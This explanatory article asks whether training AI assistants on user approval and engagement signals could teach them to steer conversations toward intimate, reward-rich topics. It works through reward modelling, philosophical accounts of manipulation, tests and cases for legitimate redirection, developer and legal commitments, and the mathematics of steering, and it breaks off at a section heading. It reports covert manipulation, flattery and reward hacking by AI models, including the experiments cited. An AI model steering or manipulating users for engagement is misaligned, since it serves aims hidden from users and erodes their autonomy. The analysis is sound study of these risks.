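# Conversational steering toward reward-rich topics in deployed AI assistants

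## What steering is and how assistants are trained on reward

An AI assistant steers a conversation when it shifts the topic or emotional tone toward something the user did not ask for, and the shift serves an aim other than the user's. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies tune these models partly on signs of approval and continued use, such as ratings, emoji reactions, long conversations and return visits. If people give these signs more freely when they talk about their feelings than when they talk about formulas, this tuning might produce an assistant that changes the subject from formulas to feelings.

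In a hypothetical example, a user asks why the total in a budget spreadsheet is zero and mentions that the budget is due in the morning. The assistant explains that the column holds text instead of numbers and gives the command that converts it. Then it adds, "Deadlines like this can wear anyone down. How have you been feeling lately?" The user replies that it has been a rough month, the assistant asks what made it rough, and neither mentions the budget again in the next twenty messages.

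The topic of this exchange changed from a spreadsheet error to the user's state of mind, and its register, the emotional tone of the replies, went from neutral to intimate. Topic and register can change separately. For example, a reply full of exclamation marks about text-formatted cells changes only the register. *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) treats the topic as the unit of social talk, much as the sub-goal is the unit of talk about a task. The conversation also lost its natural end, a working formula, when it turned to the user's rough month.

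The assistant's question about feelings is a model-initiated suggestion, which is any question, offer or proposal by the assistant about where the conversation should go next. "Shall I add a chart?" is another. Uptake means that the user follows such a suggestion in the next message, as happened here. It is weak evidence of what the user wanted, because people tend to answer what they are asked. Hardy and colleagues define initiative as a participant's degree of control at a given moment, and grade a user's initiative as none, low, medium, high or abrupt. A user who answers yes or no to a chatbot's question has none, because the answer leaves the chatbot's path unchanged. A user who gives a compliant answer to a somewhat more open question has little.

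Whether the question about feelings was steering depends on its aim, which need not be an intention inside the machine. The aim can be the operator's wish for longer sessions, or just a number that training increased. If the user had written that they were about to lose their job over the budget and could not cope, the same question might have been redirection, which is a change of topic or tone made for the user's own aims or safety, or made openly under a rule the user can know. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word steering more broadly, for any follow-up question or request for information at the end of a reply. It sorts exchanges by whether the user followed the suggestion, did not follow it, or received none. By that definition, the offer of a chart is also steering. The paper's count is closer to a measure of model-initiated suggestions and their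 uptake, and a merely helpful assistant could produce a high count.

### From raw text to an assistant

Building an assistant starts with pretraining, in which engineers adjust a neural network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

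The next step is fine-tuning on example replies. Engineers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or existing models, and train the network to imitate the answers. The early recipe Lambert describes, from around the time ChatGPT came out, used about 10,000 examples; later ones use a million or more. Imitation can give an assistant habits before any training on reward. If many of the example replies end with a caring question, the model will tend to end its own replies that way.

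In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and each one receives a numerical score called the reward. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot grade every reply, so engineers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments and use its scores as the reward.

In the standard version, paid annotators see a conversation $x$ with two possible next replies and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score $r(x, y)$, and engineers fit it so that the difference between the scores predicts the choice:

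$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Reinforcement learning then raises the average score of the assistant's replies, usually with a brake:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

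The second term measures how far the behaviour of the model in training, $\pi$, has drifted from that of a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, most often the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move the assistant from the reference model, including in ways that nobody planned.

Current recipes add further stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. Training an assistant on when to ask about someone's month still depends on judgments and reactions, because a program can't check whether the question was a good idea. Companies also usually repeat the stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the production pipeline as a continuing process in which companies repeatedly update preference data and reward models. Conversations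 with one version of an assistant can therefore supply training material for the next.

### Where users' reactions come in

User feedback consists of explicit reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or a heart. Engagement metrics measure how much people use the assistant, through conversation length, number of turns and return visits. A company can use either signal at several points in the pipeline, and how strongly it affects the assistant depends a good deal on where it is used.

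User feedback acts most directly as reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would put a heart on a reply. The training set held a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a 1 or a 0 for heart or no heart. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart in normal use, so the team raised the share of hearted replies in the set to one in ten. They then trained versions of the assistant against three reward models together. The helpfulness and safety models, both based on annotators' judgments, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of reward signals and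 their relative weighting shapes the behaviour that training produces, and mentions an update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward.

A company can also use the signals to filter training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each prompt from real traffic, a model writes several candidate replies. Reward models score them, and the best one enters the next fine-tuning set if its score exceeds a threshold. The main score comes from a model of annotators' preferences. Two more models help with the ranking, one predicting whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes and the other whether the user will give a thumbs up. The assistant therefore learns to imitate replies chosen partly because they were predicted to keep the user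 talking, which has a similar effect to rewarding it for this directly, though it never receives such a reward.

The last point of entry is the decision about which version to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI describes running small A/B tests before a launch, with measures that include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Nie and colleagues typically give each version 10% of traffic for a week and compare two engagement metrics. "Breadth" is the share of the week's periods in which a user engaged, averaged across users. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. Neither metric measures what users talked about, so a version that kept them engaged with better jokes could score the same as one that did so by asking about their troubles.

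A test between two finished versions gives less detailed feedback than a reward, which grades individual replies throughout training. But *CharacterFlywheel* states plainly that engagement is the goal and the rest is a means to it. Its developers cannot train on engagement directly, because no formula connects a user's return visit to a particular word in a reply days earlier, so they use reward models as a substitute. Han and colleagues propose combining the two methods by scoring a new version's replies with the heart model before release and holding back any version whose predicted score falls.

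### Annotators and users

Annotators and users judge replies under different conditions. Annotators follow written guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. They usually compare alternative replies, and they often have no stake in the conversation. Users judge replies to their own questions, typically see only one reply, and mostly leave no feedback. Han and colleagues argue for using user feedback because annotators' judgments may not match what the public cares about, but they acknowledge that this feedback is sparse, binary and sometimes adversarial.

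The form of the data also affects whether a model can learn that some topics earn more reward than others. In the comparison formula above, both replies answer the same conversation. Adding ten points to every score in conversations about feelings would leave the differences unchanged, so annotators' comparisons contain no information about whether talk of feelings deserves a higher score than talk of spreadsheets. A model that predicts hearts learns from single replies pooled across all conversations, so if hearts are more common in one subject than in another, the subject becomes a useful predictor. Comparisons only partly protect against learning to favor a topic, since one of two candidate replies to a spreadsheet question may bring up feelings, and an annotator may like it better.

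Feedback from either annotators or users can reflect helpfulness or engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, annotators rank replies by how engaging they are because the developers ask them to. A thumbs up from a user whose formula now works is very good evidence that the reply helped.

### One reply or a whole conversation

In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes a reply, and the reply is scored as a whole. The episode does not include what the user would have written back. Nie and colleagues also train this way, holding the earlier conversation fixed and optimising only the final reply.

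The alternative is to reward the whole conversation rather than each reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that replies which each score well may still add up to a poor result, as when an assistant drafts a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that don't fit together in one article. After each candidate reply, their method continues the conversation with a simulated user, then scores the whole conversation on task success and a language model's rating of interactivity, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question adds nothing to the article by itself, but it can now earn credit for the better article it leads to. *CollabLLM*'s reward is built around the user's goal. If conversation length replaced that goal, the same method could credit "How have you been feeling lately?" for the twenty messages that followed (the mathematics of reward over several turns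 makes this precise).

Rewarding whole conversations is harder than rewarding single replies. The reward typically arrives only when the conversation ends, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that learning from such late signals alone takes many samples and can settle on spurious solutions. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) nonetheless records a shift in research toward this approach. The two kinds of reward also overlap somewhat. For example, a single reply can be scored on the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes, so its reward already takes into account what the user does next.

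### Three claims to keep apart

Showing that assistants learn to steer requires separate evidence that some topics earn more reward than others, that the assistant moves users toward those topics, and that training on the reward caused it to do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users put a heart on one in a thousand replies about spreadsheets and five in a thousand about feelings. Feelings would then be a reward-rich topic, meaning a subject on which replies earn more reward on average. A reward model can pick up this pattern whether the replies about feelings are better or the people who discuss feelings give hearts more readily. The pattern could exist without steering. Training might make replies warmer in conversations that were already about feelings, without moving conversations about spreadsheets toward feelings.

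To show that an assistant moves users between topics, researchers need conversations in which the user was on one topic, the assistant suggested another, and the user followed. A growing share of emotional talk in a company's logs is not enough, because users may be raising the subject themselves, or different people may be signing up. To count as steering, the assistant's suggestion must also have served something other than the user's aims.

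Even a clear record of such movement would not show what caused it. The habit might come from the pretraining text or the example replies rather than from the reward. The cleanest way to find out is to train two copies of a model from the same starting point on the same data, one with the reward in question and one without it, and compare how often each changes the subject.

A developer can also produce the behaviour by asking for it. Most assistants run with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally does not see. One line telling the assistant to take an interest in the user's life and end with a personal question could produce the spreadsheet exchange above without any learning from reward. Wu and colleagues use a similar instruction to encourage follow-up and clarifying questions from an untuned comparison model. OpenAI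 has changed ChatGPT's behaviour within hours by editing its system prompt, without retraining. A developer might write several such instructions, try each on live users and keep the one that produces the longest conversations. Engagement would then have shaped the assistant without changing the model, so comparing training runs would not reveal the effect.

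## Telling steering from legitimate redirection

A log of the spreadsheet conversation would show that the assistant asked about the user's feelings, but not why. Philosophers who study manipulation have a similar problem, since a friend and a flatterer can use the same words. Manipulation differs from steering, because people can manipulate someone without changing the subject, and an assistant can steer a conversation from formulas to football without doing anything as serious. But the philosophers' disagreements help show what to look at when a change of subject might not be legitimate.

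### Accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) explains that an influence is hidden when people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The user with the budget noticed the question about feelings, but could not easily discover whether the assistant asks such questions because they prolong conversations. If it does, and if the question worked because the user was tired and worried, the question fits the definition reasonably well.

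The definition has trouble with influence that isn't hidden. Most people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out this objection at length. A companion app that answers a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay raises the same problem. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention needs to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about the intention too.

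In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation by what it does to the person. A manipulator leads someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals those states should meet. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice at hand. On this account, a guilt trip is manipulative even when everyone can see it, because the guilt is excessive.

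On Noggle's account, the timing of the question about feelings matters a lot. Feeling low after a rough month is appropriate, so the question produced no misplaced emotion, but twenty messages about the month took attention away from a budget due in the morning. If the budget had been finished, Noggle would have little to object to. Susser and colleagues might still object if the assistant had hidden its reason for asking and exploited the user's loneliness.

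Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" adds akratic choices, in which people act against their better judgment. A user may be making such a choice if they know it is time to return to the budget but keep chatting because every reply ends with another friendly question. It is still unclear whether manipulative pressure generally works this way.

The accounts so far fit people better than language models, which may have no view about which emotions are appropriate. Michael Klenk's account doesn't require such a view. He holds that someone manipulates another person by influencing them while disregarding whether the method gives them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This describes training on user reactions fairly well, because a heart reaction counts the same whether the reply gave the user a good reason to keep talking or just made it hard to stop. But the account may be too broad. Almost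 any training on approval disregards reasons to some extent, so much ordinary chatbot warmth would count as manipulation.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, deal specifically with systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They consider four properties:

- An incentive exists when influencing people would increase the system's reward in training. 
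- Intent exists when the behaviour can be understood as planning toward an objective. One possible sign is that the system changes its methods when circumstances change and keeps its influence. The authors do not mean this as a claim about machine minds.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm, in one version they discuss, means that the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

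Each property is hard to use alone. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Judging harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the budget user might have finished the budget or sat worrying until midnight. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it and as coercion if they don't, though "coercion" seems too strong for a companion app's plea that the user sees, resents and ignores.

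The accounts differ most over habits that nobody planned. An assistant might ask about feelings only because the example replies it was trained on did. It would then have no intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, and it would not meet Noggle's 1996 definition, which requires an attempt to lead someone astray. Klenk's account could still apply, since neither the assistant's behavior nor its training depended on whether the user had reason to change the subject.

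Researchers cannot avoid these questions by searching conversations for manipulative tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, and others had none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from existing automated methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a covert incentive alone shifted people's choices nearly as much as explicit psychological strategies did. An assistant with a hidden aim may therefore influence people considerably without saying anything that looks suspicious.

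### Five working tests

The accounts point to five questions to ask when an assistant makes an unprompted suggestion that changes the topic or register. Whose aim does the suggestion serve? Is the assistant open about the change? Would the user endorse it if told the reason? How easily can the user decline? Would the assistant still make the suggestion if the new topic earned no extra reward?

Many suggestions serve both the user and the company, since a user who gets a useful chart is more likely to come back. A practical test of a suggestion's aim is whether the user's interests alone would explain it. They easily explain the offer of a chart, but they explain the question about feelings only if the user showed more distress than a deadline normally causes.

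Users can already see an assistant's suggestion, so openness means telling them the reason for it. A label, a sentence in the reply or a published rule can do this. How much users need to know is less clear. They may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is operating, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which of these makes an influence covert. A line in a privacy policy about using feedback to improve the service tells users very little about why a reply includes a question about their month. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explores a more direct kind of openness by testing whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation can counter its effect on users' beliefs.

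A company can ask users what they would endorse. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. Later approval is weaker evidence, since months of intimate conversation might alter what a person approves of. People also tend to say yes when asked whether a system has changed them. It is probably better to ask in advance and give the reason. Few people with a budget due in the morning would agree if told, "The assistant will sometimes ask about your feelings, because people who discuss them stay longer."

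The question about declining covers nagging and pleading, which an openness test misses. If the user writes "I'm fine, back to the budget", a well-behaved assistant goes back to the budget and does not ask again two replies later. Reviewers can check this directly in the logs. It also matters how awkward it is to decline. An offer of a chart is easy to ignore, but ignoring a declaration of affection can feel rude, even when it comes from a machine.

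The last question is a thought experiment that a developer could carry out by removing the bonus a topic carries while keeping the reward for helping. The developer could score each reply against the average for its topic, train a second copy of the assistant on those scores, and count how often each copy turns the conversation from spreadsheets to feelings. Removing all reward would be a poor test, since the assistant may also have learned useful habits from reward, such as asking clarifying questions. A suggestion that passes the test could still be steering, because the turn to feelings may come from a system prompt written to lengthen conversations.

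### Six cases

The table applies the questions to a typical version of each case. "Extra reward" includes payment in the case of advertising.

| Case | Whose aim? | Open? | Would the user endorse it? | Easy to decline? | Made without extra reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line referral | User's safety | Yes | Usually, perhaps only later | Yes | Yes |
| Clarifying question | User's task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
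| Tutor returning to the lesson | Student's learning | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Refusal that offers another subject | Safety of others | If the refusal is explicit | Not always | The offer, yes; the refusal, no | Yes |
| Unrequested turn to intimacy | Longer use | No, the reason is hidden | Unlikely | Awkward | Probably not |
| Unlabelled sponsored suggestion | Advertiser's sales | No | Unlikely | Only if the user notices | No |

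A crisis-line referral abruptly changes the topic and register of a conversation. A user discussing an essay writes that they can't see a way to go on, and the assistant stops discussing the essay and gives a helpline number. The company may also want to protect itself from lawsuits, but the user's safety is enough to explain the referral. If the user had only written that the essay was killing them, the referral would be an irritating mistake, but it still wouldn't be steering.

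Clarifying questions are harder to judge because they are an easy way to keep people talking. An assistant may need to ask "Is this budget for one month or the whole year?" to know which formula to write, but the answer to "What does this budget mean to you?" probably wouldn't change what it writes. Someone reading a log can often tell whether a question was needed by checking whether the answer affected the assistant's next reply.

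A tutor that answers a question about football in one line and returns to fractions overrides what the student wants at that moment. The student's earlier decision to take the lessons justifies this, though the justification is weaker if a parent or school made the decision. Carroll and colleagues give the related example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. It has to influence students to be useful, and people can meaningfully ask for that influence. But a tutor is steering if its developer rewards it for minutes of use and it therefore keeps finding new lessons for a student who has already mastered fractions.

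When a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock and the assistant declines but offers a locksmith's number, the assistant is applying a rule the user can know about, and its offer stays close to what the user might legitimately need. If the assistant began talking about the history of locks without saying it had refused, the user could not tell whether it was following a safety rule or had misunderstood the question. An offer to write a romantic story would also be suspect, because neither the request nor the rule explains it.

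Steering is clearest when an assistant turns the conversation to intimacy, as when one working on a budget writes, "I love how your mind works. Tell me something you've never told anyone." Some users might enjoy this and say so if asked, but that doesn't settle whose aim the message served. On an app where the user has set up a romantic partner, the same message might be what the user signed up for, so whether it counts as steering depends on the product as well as the words.

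A sponsored suggestion serves an advertiser whether or not it is labeled. If someone asks for a hiking route and the assistant adds a clearly labeled advertisement for boots, the user knows why it is there and can discount it, so the redirection is open. Without the label, the user will probably take the advertisement for disinterested advice.

### When redirection is unwelcome

These tests may seem too generous to companies, which can defend almost any change of subject as good for the user. The debate over nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that lead people toward better ones, shows why a benefit to the user is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most people think an influence can be wrongfully manipulative even when it benefits its target and is meant to. One common explanation is that such influence interferes with people's ability to make their own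 decisions. Shen and colleagues add that moving users away from a considered personal choice may benefit the population but still be paternalistic toward the individual.

OpenAI addresses this problem in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company warns against models that optimise for immediate approval and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". It suggests instead that a model raise considerations the user may have missed, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, without treating a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Following this approach in the budget conversation, the assistant could mention that the user sounds exhausted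 and let the user choose whether to talk about it.

A dispute in autumn 2025 showed how strongly users can object to being redirected for safety reasons. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon override the user's choice of model in some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, and send them to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o, which many of them valued for its warmth, noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Many complained that they were paying for a particular model, that they were not in crisis and that nobody had asked them.

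Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied publicly that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a model designed to handle them with more care. He said the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

The topic stayed the same in these conversations, but the register could change noticeably. The switching was probably not steering for engagement, because OpenAI's stated aim was safety and a company trying to maximise engagement would be unlikely to choose a measure that annoyed some of its most attached customers. It was still poor redirection for users who were not in danger, because they could not easily decline it and had to ask to learn that it had happened. Turley's description also covered far more conversations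 than the example of acute distress in the September announcement.

OpenAI had a serious argument for overriding a user's choice of model in an emergency. Someone in a crisis may be attached to the very model that is handling the crisis badly, and might refuse a switch they would later be glad of. But that argument doesn't justify switching models without telling the user, or doing so for anyone who mentions a sad day. A short notice beside each affected reply would have met much of the objection while keeping the protection.

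### What developers and lawmakers have written

The major developers have publicly rejected engagement as an aim in itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a section of the Spec called "No other objectives", which states OpenAI's intention to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Under the constitution, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interests, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Anthropic's standard for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to the endorsement test above.

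Such commitments restrict what a company tries to do, but an assistant can learn to steer without anyone intending it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and calls this a serious bug. The word "non-beneficial" is also open to interpretation. Someone has to decide whether the twenty messages about a rough month benefited the user, and if the company decides by looking at thumbs up or return visits, the commitment may not restrain it much.

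In the March description of the Spec, the model may adjust its tone or style to implicit cues, but it may depart from its default truthfulness and objectivity only if a user or developer explicitly asks. This is sensible for most purposes, since people don't want to have to ask explicitly for a friendlier answer. But it makes a gradual drift from neutral to intimate harder to identify as a violation than a false statement.

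In its "red-line principles", OpenAI also promises never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 Spec with its predecessor and found these principles unchanged and the documents similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic writes in its constitution that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

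Legislation on companion chatbots deals more with specific safeguards. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some products, such as customer service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, so the referral in the table is a legal duty for these products. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

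The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in its draft measures on human-like AI interaction, released for public comment in December 2025, though the binding rules may differ. The draft would forbid providers from designing services with the goal of inducing dependence or replacing social contact, and from using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services would have to offer a convenient way out and stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would make ease of declining a legal requirement.

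An early version of California's SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging increased engagement or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. The legislature removed that provision before passing the bill.

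## Why a reward could teach an assistant to change the subject

Training could produce steering that nobody planned if changing the subject raised the quantity that training maximises. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each reply the assistant could make to the conversation so far. The index $t$ counts the assistant's turns from 0 to the last turn, $T$, and $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one turn away counts for 90% of its value and a reward ten turns away for about 35%. At $\gamma = 0$, only the reward for the current turn counts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible conversations,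 since both the assistant's replies and the user's answers vary.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) applies this objective to conversations. The state is everything said so far, the action is a whole reply, and the user's next message depends on both. A reply can therefore earn reward directly and also lead to more reward later by influencing what the user talks about, much as a recommender system can get more clicks by changing what its users like.

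Lambert gives $\gamma = 1$ as the usual discount factor for language models, but this value applies to the tokens within a single reply. In the standard setup, the episode ends with the reply, so training behaves as if $\gamma$ were 0 from one turn to the next.

### When steering pays

Suppose that talk about a task earns 0.1 a turn and personal talk earns 0.3. The assistant can answer the next budget question, or it can spend the turn asking how the user feels. The steering turn earns 0, and the user takes up the new subject half the time. Either way, $n$ more turns follow. Without discounting, the expected totals are:

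$$\text{staying: } 0.1 + 0.1n \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1n) = 0.2n$$

Steering pays once $n$ exceeds 1. With two turns to go it earns 0.4 against 0.3, and with twenty it earns 4.0 against 2.1.

Discounting replaces $n$ with $S = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n$, and steering earns more reward once $S$ exceeds 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this still takes only two turns. At $\gamma = 0.5$, $S$ stays below 1 however long the conversation lasts. At $\gamma = 0$ the assistant compares 0.1 with zero and stays on the topic of the budget.

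The result also depends on how often users take up the new subject. If only one in ten did, $S$ would have to exceed 5, which takes eight turns at $\gamma = 0.9$. An assistant that could tell which users were likely to follow would do better by steering only them.

Steering can earn more reward than staying on topic even if no topic is reward-rich. Suppose every turn earns 0.1, finishing the budget would take two more turns, and a personal conversation would last twenty. Staying on the budget earns 0.3 and steering earns 1.1 on average, because a sum of positive rewards grows with the length of the conversation.

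### Why a topic bonus can cancel out

The main objection is that much current training compares replies only with other replies to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and training credits each reply only for how it scores relative to the group. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a simple version, in which a reply's advantage is its reward minus the average of the $G$ replies in its group:

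$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Training then follows the advantage instead of the raw reward. Suppose four replies to a message about a rough month score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for quality, and the reward model adds 5 points to each because the subject is personal. The advantages are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15 with or without the 5 points. The bonus depends only on the prompt, so all four replies receive it and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Replies to the budget question form their own group, and training never compares them with replies about the rough month.

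The cancellation is not peculiar to GRPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy under a reward $r$ and a penalty for drifting from the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all replies to $x$ add up to 1. A bonus that depends only on $x$ multiplies every term by the same factor, including $Z(x)$, and drops out. This goes further than the earlier point about annotators' comparisons. A reward model trained on hearts may have learned the bonus perfectly, and single-reply training on its scores would still give the assistant no reason to pursue the topic.

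An assistant will not necessarily learn to start personal conversations just because people give them more hearts. If personal topics widened the gap between scores for good and bad replies, as well as raising all the scores, training would have a stronger effect on how the assistant replies in personal conversations, but it still would not reward switching to one from a spreadsheet task.

The argument requires that prompts come from a fixed dataset. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which deals with choosing a different model for each turn, states that in its setting a conversation splits into independent single-turn problems only if the user's later messages do not depend on what came before. That condition fails when a user answers a question about their month, because the answer depends on the earlier question.

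Steering could arise in five ways. The reward may favour something in the reply itself, such as its tone or subject. A habit learned in one kind of conversation may spread to others. The reward may take later turns into account. Developers may select training data by comparing ratings across prompts. They may also select versions of the assistant by how many users return.

### Rewards for what a reply contains

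Subtracting the group's average reward removes only the reward that all the replies share. If one of sixteen replies to a budget question ends with "How have you been feeling lately?" and the reward model scores it above the rest, training will make replies like it more likely.

A model that predicts hearts could easily attribute them to the assistant's emotional wording when they were really due to the subject the user raised. In its training data, emotional words often appear in both the user's message and the assistant's reply, and hearts are correlated with both. The model may therefore predict too many hearts for an emotional reply to a dry question. The assistant can then earn a higher reward by bringing up emotional subjects that the user didn't raise.

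In an experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a language model developed a favoured subject. They trained it for 200 steps to write short stories, with sixteen stories per prompt, using a reward model of readers' preferences. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. In a parallel experiment on counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In both experiments, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. This is the usual sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by a shortcut that does not improve its replies.

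These runs used single replies and the group average, so the cancellation did not prevent them from settling on one theme. But a galaxy fits more easily into a story than into an answer about a formula. Any reward for helpfulness would heavily penalize answering a formula question with space travel, but it would penalize a correct formula followed by one friendly question much less.

A shift in tone would be even easier, since almost any reply can become warmer without becoming less accurate. *Position* (2026) argues that asking people which of two replies is better already puts too much weight on immediate emotional comfort and smooth conversation. Developers can correct for some of this by controlling for features they have thought to count. Nie and colleagues, for example, filter their comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour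 either for its own sake.

Rewarding a model for what its replies contain doesn't necessarily make conversations longer. Meta's models trained on heart reactions said goodbye more often and asked fewer follow-up questions.

### Habits that spread

An assistant might also steer a conversation when the reward is sensible. When a user describes a rough month, a caring question is often the best reply, and training rightly makes such questions more common. But the same network also answers questions about spreadsheets, and the habit of asking caring questions may carry over to those conversations.

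There is some evidence that rewarded habits spread. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings and found that harmful behaviour learned in one scenario consistently appeared in related ones, and often in different kinds of conversation. Baldo and colleagues found that rewarded patterns spread to the reasoning their model wrote before its replies, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning. Neither experiment measured whether the model changed the subject.

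Training on a broad mix of conversations tends to discourage an assistant from changing the subject. If the mix includes budget questions and rewards useful answers to them, responding with an irrelevant personal question should score lower than a plain answer and become rarer. The habit is more likely to survive in kinds of conversation that training barely covers.

### Rewards that count later turns

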